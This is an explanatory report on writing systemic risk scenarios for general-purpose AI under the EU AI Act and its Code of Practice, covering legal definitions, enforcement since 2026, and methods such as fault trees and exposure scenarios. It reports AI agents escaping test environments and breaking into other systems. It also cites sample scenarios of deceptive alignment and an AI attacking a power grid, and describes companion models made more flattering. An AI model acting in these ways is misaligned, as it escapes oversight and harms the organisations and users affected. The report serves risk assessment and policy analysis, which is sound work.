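# Building scenarios for diffuse societal risks from general-purpose AI

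## What EU law means by a systemic risk scenario

In the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence, a systemic risk scenario is an account of how a general-purpose AI model could cause large-scale harm. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the systemic risks from those models. An accompanying code of practice sets out a way to do this, and writing scenarios is one of the early steps.

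Diffuse risks are risks of large-scale harm that need no single attacker and no single incident. For example, millions of people may take slightly distorted advice from the same chatbot, or hundreds of firms may stop working on the same afternoon because they all depend on one model. Attack scenarios are easier to write because they have an attacker, a series of steps and a victim, as when a terrorist group uses a model to get past a difficult step in making a pathogen, or a gang uses one to break into a hospital network. EU law covers diffuse risks, though less firmly than attacks, because of one definition and how the drafters of the code applied it.

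### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) analyse and criticise them in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it and the people who use them.

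The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risks, several of them diffuse. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 110* lists disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or a whole field of activity. Under the same recital, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recitals create no duties of their own, but they explain the law and guide its interpretation.

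"Systemic risk" has other meanings outside EU law. Hacker and colleagues recount that in finance it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure brings down others. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an international expert review, uses the term for harms that follow from the wide use of AI across society, whichever model is involved. The EU definition is based on the capabilities of the most advanced models. An attack with a single model can therefore be a systemic risk in EU law even if no system collapses. A slow social harm to which old and new models contribute equally may not be covered by the law at all.

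This definition affects few companies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models on other criteria. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

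### From a list of risks to a decision

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not mention scenarios. Those come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act but may demonstrate compliance by other suitable means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

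In an invented example, other companies have built a provider's model into companion apps, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the provider first lists risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types of risk, which concern safety, public health, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, so the provider would list the risk that the companion apps harm it. The provider must take into account general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, reports of serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. According to one of the Code's recitals, providers should also extrapolate current adoption rates, so if use of a companion app is growing fast,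 the provider should consider next year's likely users as well as current ones.

The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list and decides which are systemic risks stemming from its model. If it keeps the risk to mental health, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for it, and Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling that builds on those scenarios and uses at least state-of-the-art methods. Under Measure 3.4 the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm, which it may express in words ("moderate"), in a matrix or as a probability distribution. It then compares the result with its own acceptance criteria, set under Measure 4.1, and may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

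The order matters a great deal for diffuse risks because the provider has to judge whether a harm is systemic before writing the scenario that first describes it carefully. If the provider had decided at Measure 2.1 that the companion apps posed no systemic risk, the Code would not have required a scenario, modelling or an estimate. A sensible provider will sketch a few rough scenarios while it is still deciding which risks to list, which the Code does not prohibit.

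### No fixed format, but a habit of thinking about attackers

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk, in an "appropriate" number and at an "appropriate" level of detail. The glossary adds little, defining a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Neither passage prescribes a format or requires an attacker, a starting date or a story. A diagram of causes that reinforce one another could satisfy the wording, as could an exercise that assumes a severe shock and works out how well a sector would cope.

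The next step is systemic risk modelling, which the Code's glossary defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. The glossary notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling", which the drafters avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. But the comparison still encourages modellers to use the cybersecurity format, which usually begins with an adversary and its goals.

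The same assumption appears in the rules on testing. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" could. A scenario about companion apps may have no misuse actor, so evaluators would have no one whose skill they need to match. Appendix 3.2 also requires tests to match the expected context of use, including the software and tools around the model, and this requirement suits ordinary use. The Code therefore emphasises attackers but does not exclude other causes, so a pathway can start with a software update or a change in how employers hire.

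Scenarios also affect a provider's duties beyond the risk assessment. The provider can reduce some of them, including the duty to give outside evaluators access after release, if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the provider must, among other conditions, foresee no materially different scenario for the new model. If its scenarios all concern attackers, a model with the same abilities and ten times the users may appear to meet this condition. Anyone judging a set of scenarios should therefore check whether any of them would have a different outcome if only the model's reach grew.

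The AI Office receives a Model Report, whose contents Measure 7.3 prescribes. The provider must describe how it identified risks, explain its assumptions about how people would use the model and integrate it into products, and describe the results of its risk modelling. The scenarios are not a separate item, but for a diffuse risk the assumptions about use make up most of the scenario, so a supervisor could reconstruct a good part of it from a candid report.

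### Compulsory risks and risks to consider

Appendix 1.4 of the Code names four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess, whatever its own analysis shows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks;
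- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Most of these risks come from a particular actor, which in the case of loss of control is the model. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a diffuse risk, and its description mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. But the description also uses the word "strategic", which suggests that somebody is acting with a purpose, so a chatbot that misinforms voters because it is unreliable is a poor fit.

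Appendix 1.1 is much wider. Its examples include risks to critical sectors and infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their lists. A provider therefore has to consider elections and discrimination, but it can conclude that no systemic risk of that kind stems from its model. It has to describe the identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office can question the conclusion.

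Providers sort the list using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. The "essential" characteristics repeat the Act's three conditions. Another six, called "contributing" characteristics, inform the judgement. The last column below is an interpretation and is not in the Code.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Kind of harm it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier | Attacks in which lack of skill was the obstacle; also new kinds of delegation to AI |
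| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Harm through ordinary use by many people |
| High velocity | The risk can materialise faster than anyone can respond | Sudden attacks and sudden outages |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Failures that spread between organisations |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm leaves lasting changes | Attacks with permanent damage; slow social change |
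| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Attacks; failure of a service on which many depend |

Speed and asymmetry fit an attack much better than a gradual erosion of trust, but they are only contributing characteristics. A slow harm with no identifiable trigger can still qualify as a systemic risk through its reach and permanence if it meets the three essential conditions. Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, is also useful for writing diffuse scenarios. It begins with weapons and hacking, but later includes discriminatory bias, the tendency to produce misinformation, unreliable performance, the number of users, interactions with other AI systems, and the vulnerability of the social environment in which people use the model.

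### How rights and democracy left the compulsory list

The division between compulsory risks and risks to consider came out of a dispute in the spring of 2025. In March, the drafters presented the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as the basis for their final round. It had one list of "selected" risks that every provider had to assess and a second, optional list. Discrimination and privacy were on the optional list and environmental harm was on neither, as noted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by CDT Europe, the European branch of the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology.

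The drafters had two main reasons. First, they acknowledged that the optional risks were serious, but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection regulation and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Second, they relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a provider was to select an optional risk for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. In a statement accompanying the final version, the chairs and vice-chairs called this link to the most advanced models the core of the definition, and urged the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. The burden on providers also played a part in the negotiations. Hacker and colleagues note that giving fundamental rights equal weight would have made that burden harder to calculate.

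Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that they had never meant to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. They thought the drafters had confused which models the duties cover with which risks providers must assess. High capability is one way to decide whether a model is covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

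CDT disputed the claim that other laws would be enough. Most of the AI Act's provisions on fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and they do not cover many products built on general-purpose models. A company that builds a recruitment tool can redesign the tool, but it can do little about a bias in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act's duties to assess risk apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and not every model provider runs one. Later events have strengthened CDT's objection, because one of the protections the drafters could point to does not yet apply. Certain users of high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy them, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies only from 2 December 2027.

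The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. It replaced the optional list with examples in Appendix 1.1 that signatories must take into account, but the compulsory list still has no separate entry for discrimination, privacy or elections. Hacker and colleagues call this a "fundamental rights gap", because the indirect route through Measure 2.1 leaves it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will examine such risks in practice.

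Much of the disagreement is about the word "specific", and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. Under the strictest, a whole category of risk must be new with the most advanced models. Hardly anything would then count, since older models can also help with disinformation and cyberattacks. Under the broadest, a risk need only arise from something advanced models can do, such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination would then count, even though older models write text too. Hacker and colleagues would welcome a more open rule of this sort, but they conclude that the law supports a middle reading, in which a risk is specific if its level, the combination of probability and severity, is significantly higher with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. This reading fits the Act's general definition of risk and the recital's statement that risks increase with capabilities.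 It also means that even a very high risk is not systemic if older models pose it to the same degree.

Their conclusion makes it hard to write a scenario for a diffuse risk, because the scenario has to show that a new model makes a difference to the harm. If recruitment tools built on older models already turn away qualified applicants from some group, and tools built on a new model do so at the same rate in the same number of firms, the scenario describes no systemic risk, however many people lose out. A writer could argue that there is a difference if the new model is good enough that employers let it make decisions they used to make themselves. The models may also differ technically. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is the type of evidence the definition calls for, though it concerns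 only one form of bias and does not establish that discrimination in general grows with capability.

The drafters seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow legal point, because the link to high-impact capabilities is part of the definition of systemic risk, not only of the rules on which models are covered. This does not mean that risks to rights and democracy belong outside the assessment by default, since the recital lists them and includes reach among the factors that increase systemic risk. The final Code's case-by-case approach is a defensible reading of the Act, but its weakness is that the provider makes the decision.

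The requirement of a significant impact on the EU market is similarly unclear. On a purely economic reading, a distorted election or a loss of privacy might not count unless it had some commercial consequence. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, but they accept that the wording is not conclusive. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, it would be prudent to also trace an economic effect in an election scenario.

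### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

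The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

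In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report of 14 October. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

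Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

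These cases concern break-ins with an identifiable date and victim. None of the public questions deals with elections, discrimination or dependence on a shared model, so providers still have no enforcement decision showing what an "appropriate" scenario for a diffuse risk looks like. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

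## When a scenario built on an actor and a pathway fits

No regulator has published a model answer, so a provider writing its first systemic risk scenarios will probably borrow a format from safety engineering. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard, or initiating event, to a concrete harm. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that specialises in managing risks from AI. On their account a well-formed scenario has five parts:

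- the initiating hazard or threat;
- the preconditions, meaning the circumstances that have to be in place;
- the intermediate events in causal order, including what people do and what state the technical systems are in;
- the barriers, meaning the points at which existing safeguards may succeed or fail;
- the final harm.

Suppose a criminal gang tries to extort money from a hospital. The hospital runs outdated software, and the gang has a model that can write working attack code. A gang member obtains a nurse's password, moves through the network and encrypts the patient records. An email filter, a monitoring team and backups could each stop or limit the attack, but all three fail. Surgeons cancel operations for nine days and several patients die.

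An actor-and-pathway scenario names who or what starts the harm and lists the steps from there to the damage. The actor can be a criminal, a misbehaving model, or an engineer who installs a faulty update. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling, which involves an adversary, as only one branch of risk modelling, and Chin (2025) makes the same distinction in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

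### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers often draw such scenarios as trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely a complex engineered system was to fail catastrophically.

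An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event. At each safeguard, the analyst draws one branch for success and another for failure. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the initiating event is the release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or access). The analyst then asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

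A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted "top event" to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Under an AND gate every cause has to occur, while under an OR gate one is enough. The hospital's top event might be that staff cannot read patient records for a day. This happens only if the main system AND the backup fail. The main system could fail because of an attack OR a power cut OR a bad update. The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. An attack plus an unrelated failure of the backup is one such set. But if the backup is on the same network and one attack can encrypt both, the attack alone is enough, which makes this the hospital's most urgent problem.

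Analysts use an event tree to lay out the sequence of events and a fault tree to estimate how likely each safeguard in that sequence is to fail. A bow-tie diagram combines the two, with the causes of a central event on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers marked on each side.

### METR's sample scenarios

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, drafted *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as an example of the safety framework that signatories of the Code have to write. It is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. Its 17 sample scenarios cover cyber offence, CBRN weapons, automated AI research and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

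In one of the cyber scenarios, an AI system explores a power grid's networks, finds weaknesses in the technology that runs the equipment, and attacks several substations at the same time. The attack gets past the safety systems and causes outages of more than a week in major population centres and "$X billion" in damage, with the amount left for the developer to fill in. The scenario covers four of the five parts in two sentences. It lacks the preconditions, because METR does not specify who is running the AI system or what access it had at the start.

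In the biological scenario, a malicious actor with basic knowledge of biology uses the model to develop a dangerous pathogen. This scenario stops earlier, before anyone releases the pathogen or falls ill. A provider could use the scenario to decide what to test, but would need to add a stage to estimate severity.

None of the 17 scenarios deals with harmful manipulation, although it is one of the four risks the Code requires providers to assess. METR also leaves the risk tier for manipulation blank and notes that developers should define a measurable one. It offers no scenarios for risks outside those four, such as discrimination or damage to democratic processes. METR describes the list as incomplete, so the gaps don't show that it considers these risks unimportant. Still, a provider that used the draft as a template would have plenty of scenarios about attackers and misbehaving models but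 none about harm from ordinary use.

### Testing a fault tree for an election

Touzet and colleagues do sketch a fault tree for an election, as a brief illustration in a table of techniques. The top event is "AI-enabled disinformation campaign successfully destabilizes a democratic election". They suggest four causes:

- AI generates highly convincing, personalised fakes;
- human overseers fail to detect the fakes;
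- AI-driven targeting delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters;
- a platform's recommendation algorithms amplify it.

An AND joins the fakes to the failure of oversight, and ORs introduce targeting and amplification.

This is a useful start for analysing a deliberate campaign. It includes the people who check content and the platforms that spread it, so an analyst would not treat the model's ability to make fakes as the whole risk. It also helps match remedies to organisations, since a model provider can make fakes harder to produce but cannot redesign another company's recommendation algorithm.

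The gates need more work, because the wording leaves open how they fit together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four causes has an independent probability of 30%. If either targeting or amplification can bring about the top event on its own, the event's probability is about 55%. If fakes and any one of the other causes are required, it is about 20%. If a campaign needs fakes, failed oversight and either targeting or amplification, it is about 5%. This last version makes the most sense, since targeting cannot destabilise an election without something to deliver. Judging a fault tree therefore means checking the gates as well as the list of causes.

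Even the corrected tree does not cover whether voters believed the fakes, changed their votes or stayed at home. "Destabilizes" also has no measurable meaning yet.

Some harms to elections fall outside the tree. A chatbot may give people last year's registration deadline because its information is out of date. Overseers looking for fakes would find nothing, because nobody has made one. Millions of unconnected users may ask for summaries of the party programmes and get the same slight slant, which no campaigner put there. Or voters may hear so much about convincing fakes that they stop believing genuine recordings. A politician could then dismiss real evidence of corruption, and trust would fall even if no fake had circulated.

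Some of this comes from the choice of top event, not from fault trees in general. If the top event were "voters miss the registration deadline because of false information", outdated answers would fit easily on a branch. Loss of trust is harder to model because it comes in degrees and affects its own causes. People who distrust official sources may turn to worse ones and become even more distrustful. A tree of yes-or-no events can't represent that feedback loop.

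### What the format takes for granted

A scenario of this type works when five assumptions hold:

- **A first event.** Something starts the chain, and without it the harm would not happen.
- **Separable steps.** An analyst can take the steps in order, and later steps do not change earlier ones.
- **A moment of harm.** There is a point before which the harm has not occurred and after which it has.
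- **A traceable cause.** An investigator could work back from the damage to the model's part in it.
- **Barriers that someone can operate.** At some stage a person or organisation could notice the danger and stop it.

The attack on the hospital meets all five. Aggregate harm, which adds up across many separate users, has no first event and no single moment of harm. If a companion app leaves some of its users more depressed, each case begins separately and none causes the others. Researchers might statistically trace a rise in depression among users to the app, but no doctor could tell which patients would have stayed well without it. Barriers that depend on spotting something unusual also fail, because each conversation looks ordinary. A writer can still describe, step by step, how one user moves from advice to reliance to harm.

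These gaps can also affect reporting. Measure 9.2 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires reports of serious incidents to include start and end dates, the chain of events and a root cause analysis that describes the model outputs involved. The dates may be approximate, and providers must also report any patterns from monitoring that they can reasonably connect to the incident. But someone must first recognise that an incident has occurred, which may never happen when the harm is spread across 10,000 unremarkable conversations.

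Cascades, in which a failure in one organisation causes failures in others, have a first event and usually a definite moment of harm, but their steps and barriers are harder to separate. Safety experts once pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes happen to line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that safety science has moved beyond this model because it treats failure as random, whereas risk depends on how a system is put together. Suppose a bank has two checks on its payments and each misses one error in ten. If the checks are independent, about one error in a hundred gets past both. If both run on the same AI model and miss the same errors, one in ten does. When a failure spreads, each barrier may belong to a different company that sees only its own part of the problem.

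Slow erosion puts all five assumptions in doubt. Lawyers who let a model draft their contracts get less practice, become worse at checking the drafts and so rely on the model more. The harm has no clear starting date, and reliance is both a cause and an effect of the loss of skill. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams for a related problem, the gradual loss of control over AI agents inside a company. These methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. More elaborate probability diagrams do not necessarily solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian networks, which link many variables by conditional probabilities, cannot directly represent feedback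 loops.

The format is harder to apply when a risk has no specific triggering event. Chin modelled six catastrophic risks under the headings of hazard, event and consequence. For a biological attack, the event is simple because someone releases the agent. For environmental harm from data centres, Chin lists increasing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event, but explains that no single event triggers the harm. For geopolitical conflict, the entry is "Could be triggered by any event". That may well be true, but it doesn't identify anything a provider could test or prevent.

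### Two calculations

The structure of a risk greatly affects its estimated probability. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has a 30% chance of success at each one if all the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If criminals make 100 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22%.

Suppose 50 million people use a companion app, and using it raises each person's chance of a moderate harm, such as a depressive episode that needs treatment, by 0.1 percentage points. We would expect 50,000 additional cases, with no single event that set them off.

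In the attack, a safeguard that halves the chance of success at any one step also halves the overall chance of success. The app has no such step. If a friend intervenes and prevents one case, the expected number of other cases does not change. To reduce the harm substantially, the provider has to change the model's behaviour for everyone or limit use by those most at risk.

The main uncertainty also differs. With the attack, it is whether the attack succeeds at all, while with the app, it is whether the 0.1% figure is right. If it is, and the cases are independent, the total will almost certainly fall within 1,000 of the expected 50,000. If the true figure is 0.01%, the expected total is 5,000. Such small effects are hard to measure. If 5% of people would have a depressive episode in the same period anyway, a trial would need roughly 750,000 people in each group to detect an increase of 0.1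 percentage points by the usual statistical standards.

Multiplying the five 30% estimates gives the right chance of completing the attack only if each estimate already takes success at the earlier steps into account. An analyst who estimates the steps separately has to assume that they are independent, but a team skilled enough for one step may be skilled enough for all five. If success at the first step guaranteed success at the rest, the chance would be 30%, over 100 times the original estimate. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. The number of possible relationships grows quickly as a model adds detail, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

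### Accident, misuse and structure

These difficulties reflect an older disagreement about where to look for the cause of a harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually divided risks from AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and therefore to remedies aimed at one user, engineer or machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how technology changes people's environment and incentives, and how those incentives in turn affect the technology.

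Their example of how incentives contribute to accidents is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. An actor-and-pathway scenario could include the disabled brake as a failed barrier, but it would suggest too narrow a remedy if it left out the pressure that led engineers to disable the brake.

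Technology can also contribute to harm when it works as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the argument, which historians still debate, that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. In such situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

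Later writers developed the idea in ways that help with slow harms. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, such as a race to release untested models; those that begin with an AI system, such as the political effects of social media algorithms; and harmful feedback loops between the two. Kilian admits that it can be hard to tell which comes first, so the categories work better as prompts for a writer than as a way to sort risks. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that analysts worry about what happens once society relies too heavily on a powerful AI system but pay less attention to how that reliance develops. A scenario that opens with "everyone depends on the model" therefore leaves out the period when someone could still have intervened.

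Diffuse risks are not always structural. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing any single person or system would not have prevented. The strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions.

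By that definition, harm to 50 million users of one companion app is diffuse but not structural, because the provider could prevent much of it by changing one model. The harm becomes structural if every provider makes its companions more flattering to keep up with the others, since users of a more cautious app can switch to a more flattering one. The difference matters for a scenario under the Code because a provider may fairly say that it cannot end such competition alone, but that does not excuse its own model's behaviour.

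A reasonable objection to the whole scheme is that most real failures mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives, and arguing about which label applies can waste a lot of time. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. For someone writing scenarios, the label matters less than the counterfactual test behind it, which is whether the harm would still occur if the named actor behaved differently.

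### The case for pathways

Pathways are still useful because they can include claims specific enough to test. A claim such as "AI will erode trust in elections" is so general that almost any evidence fits it. One step in a pathway might be "Voters who have seen a convincing fake are less likely to believe a genuine recording." Researchers can test that in an experiment, and if they find no effect, the writer has to change the scenario.

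Pathways also help a provider decide what to measure. Touzet and colleagues complain that many attempts to quantify risk start from whatever data is available rather than from an account of what causes harm. Papadatos, one of those colleagues, argues in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that risk modelling informs a provider's evaluations and mitigations because it makes explicit how a risk may arise. If a scenario of harm from a companion app depends on users talking to it for hours every night, the provider knows that a test that asks only single questions will miss the problem.

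The format can show where to intervene even when there is no triggering event. For example, Chin's environmental pathway runs from demand for AI to data centres that use a lot of energy, then to carbon-intensive power and environmental damage. Companies can make data centres more efficient, and suppliers can provide cleaner energy. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour until people can no longer afford to meet their basic needs, is less helpful to a provider. It starts with broadly capable AI, which most people want, so most of the possible measures come later, in how society integrates AI and supports those who lose work.

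A writer can also make many diffuse harms manageable by splitting them up. The risk to an election could become four scenarios, about wrong voting information, slanted summaries, a deliberate campaign and falling trust. The scenarios about voting information and the campaign have clear enough steps for a tree, but the other two need a different method. Touzet and colleagues also describe a framework that adds "propagation operators" to ordinary pathways, including accumulation, correlation and the gradual spread of a technology through society. A writer can use them to note where a small harm multiplies, but has to estimate how fast separately.

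Harms that a provider splits into separate scenarios may make one another worse. Wrong answers about voting could reduce trust in election officials, which could make a later disinformation campaign more effective. If the provider judged each scenario separately, it might find all of them acceptable and never consider the combination. It should therefore record the links between scenarios and assess at least one in which several of the harms occur together.

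The case for building a scenario on an actor and a pathway is strongest for attacks, because analysts have already broken them down into steps. Carlucci and colleagues note that a cyberattack scenario can draw on an established catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of threat intelligence. They found no comparable basis for loss of control, which has no agreed breakdown into steps and no historical catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. Many diffuse harms fall between these two cases. Public health researchers and election scholars have relevant data, but it describes populations and trends rather than the stages of an attack.

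### Matching the format to the risk

A quick test is to remove the actor or event that starts the harm from a draft scenario and see how much of the harm remains. The hospital keeps working without the gang, so the format fits. Removing any one user of the companion app leaves almost all the harm in place, so the writer should start from the number of people exposed. If hundreds of firms rely on one model and a faulty update disables it, removing the update prevents that day's outage, but a power cut or a cyberattack could cause the same outage a month later. That scenario should focus on the firms' shared dependence and include the update as an example.

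Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which formal method suits which class of AI risk, so the matches below are suggestions. Many real risks will need more than one row.

| Shape of the risk | Example | Format to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger leads through several steps to damage | A gang uses a model to attack a hospital | Actor-and-pathway scenario, drawn as an event tree | Steps may depend on one another |
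| Several causes could produce one well-defined failure | Hospital staff cannot read patient records for a day | Fault tree | A narrow top event excludes relevant causes |
| Many people each face a small added chance of harm | A companion app leaves some users more depressed | Exposure scenario, which combines the number of people exposed with the added chance of harm | The result depends on a small effect that is hard to measure |
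| A failure spreads, or many organisations fail together | Hundreds of firms lose the model on which they all rely | Control-structure analysis, which maps who controls what and with what feedback, followed by a stress test | It needs information from many organisations |
| Small changes build up and reinforce one another (accumulative risk) | Lawyers lose the skill to check a model's drafts | Feedback map, which shows the circles of causes, with indicators to watch | Loops are easy to draw and hard to test |
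| Affected people know things about the harm that the provider does not | Job applicants keep receiving unexplained rejections | Participatory writing, in which affected people help to write the scenario, combined with another format | Participants may not be able to see the model's role |
| Several kinds of harm interact | Wrong voting information, a disinformation campaign and falling trust affect the same election | A set of linked scenarios, including one in which the harms occur together | The links are often the least certain part |

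## Defining the harm, the baseline and the model's share

After choosing a format, a provider still has to define the scenario's endpoint, the measurable harm with which it ends. The endpoint is the top event in a fault tree, or what an exposure scenario counts. One example is "eligible voters who do not vote because of wrong information", which names a group of people, something that happens to them and a cause. Researchers could estimate the number by asking a sample of non-voters what they had believed about the date, the place and the documents they needed. "Damage to democracy" is too vague to be an endpoint, because two careful analysts could study the same election and disagree about whether it had happened.

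It helps to name the system at risk first. Democracy, for example, includes voting procedures, the news media and the courts that settle disputed results, and each can fail in its own way. The endpoints below are examples.

| Vague harm | System at risk | Possible endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to democracy | Voting procedure | Eligible voters who do not vote in a national election because of wrong information |
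| Harm to mental health | Public mental health services | Extra weeks that patients wait for treatment |
| Loss of professional skill | Legal checking of contracts | Serious errors per 100 drafts that lawyers miss when they work without a model |
| Economic disruption | Card payments | Hours in which shops cannot take cards because a shared model has failed |

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) can serve as a checklist of areas to consider. It sorts the risks discussed in 86 academic documents into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The categories are listed alphabetically, and the taxonomy does not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, so a category's presence shows only that academics have written about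 it.

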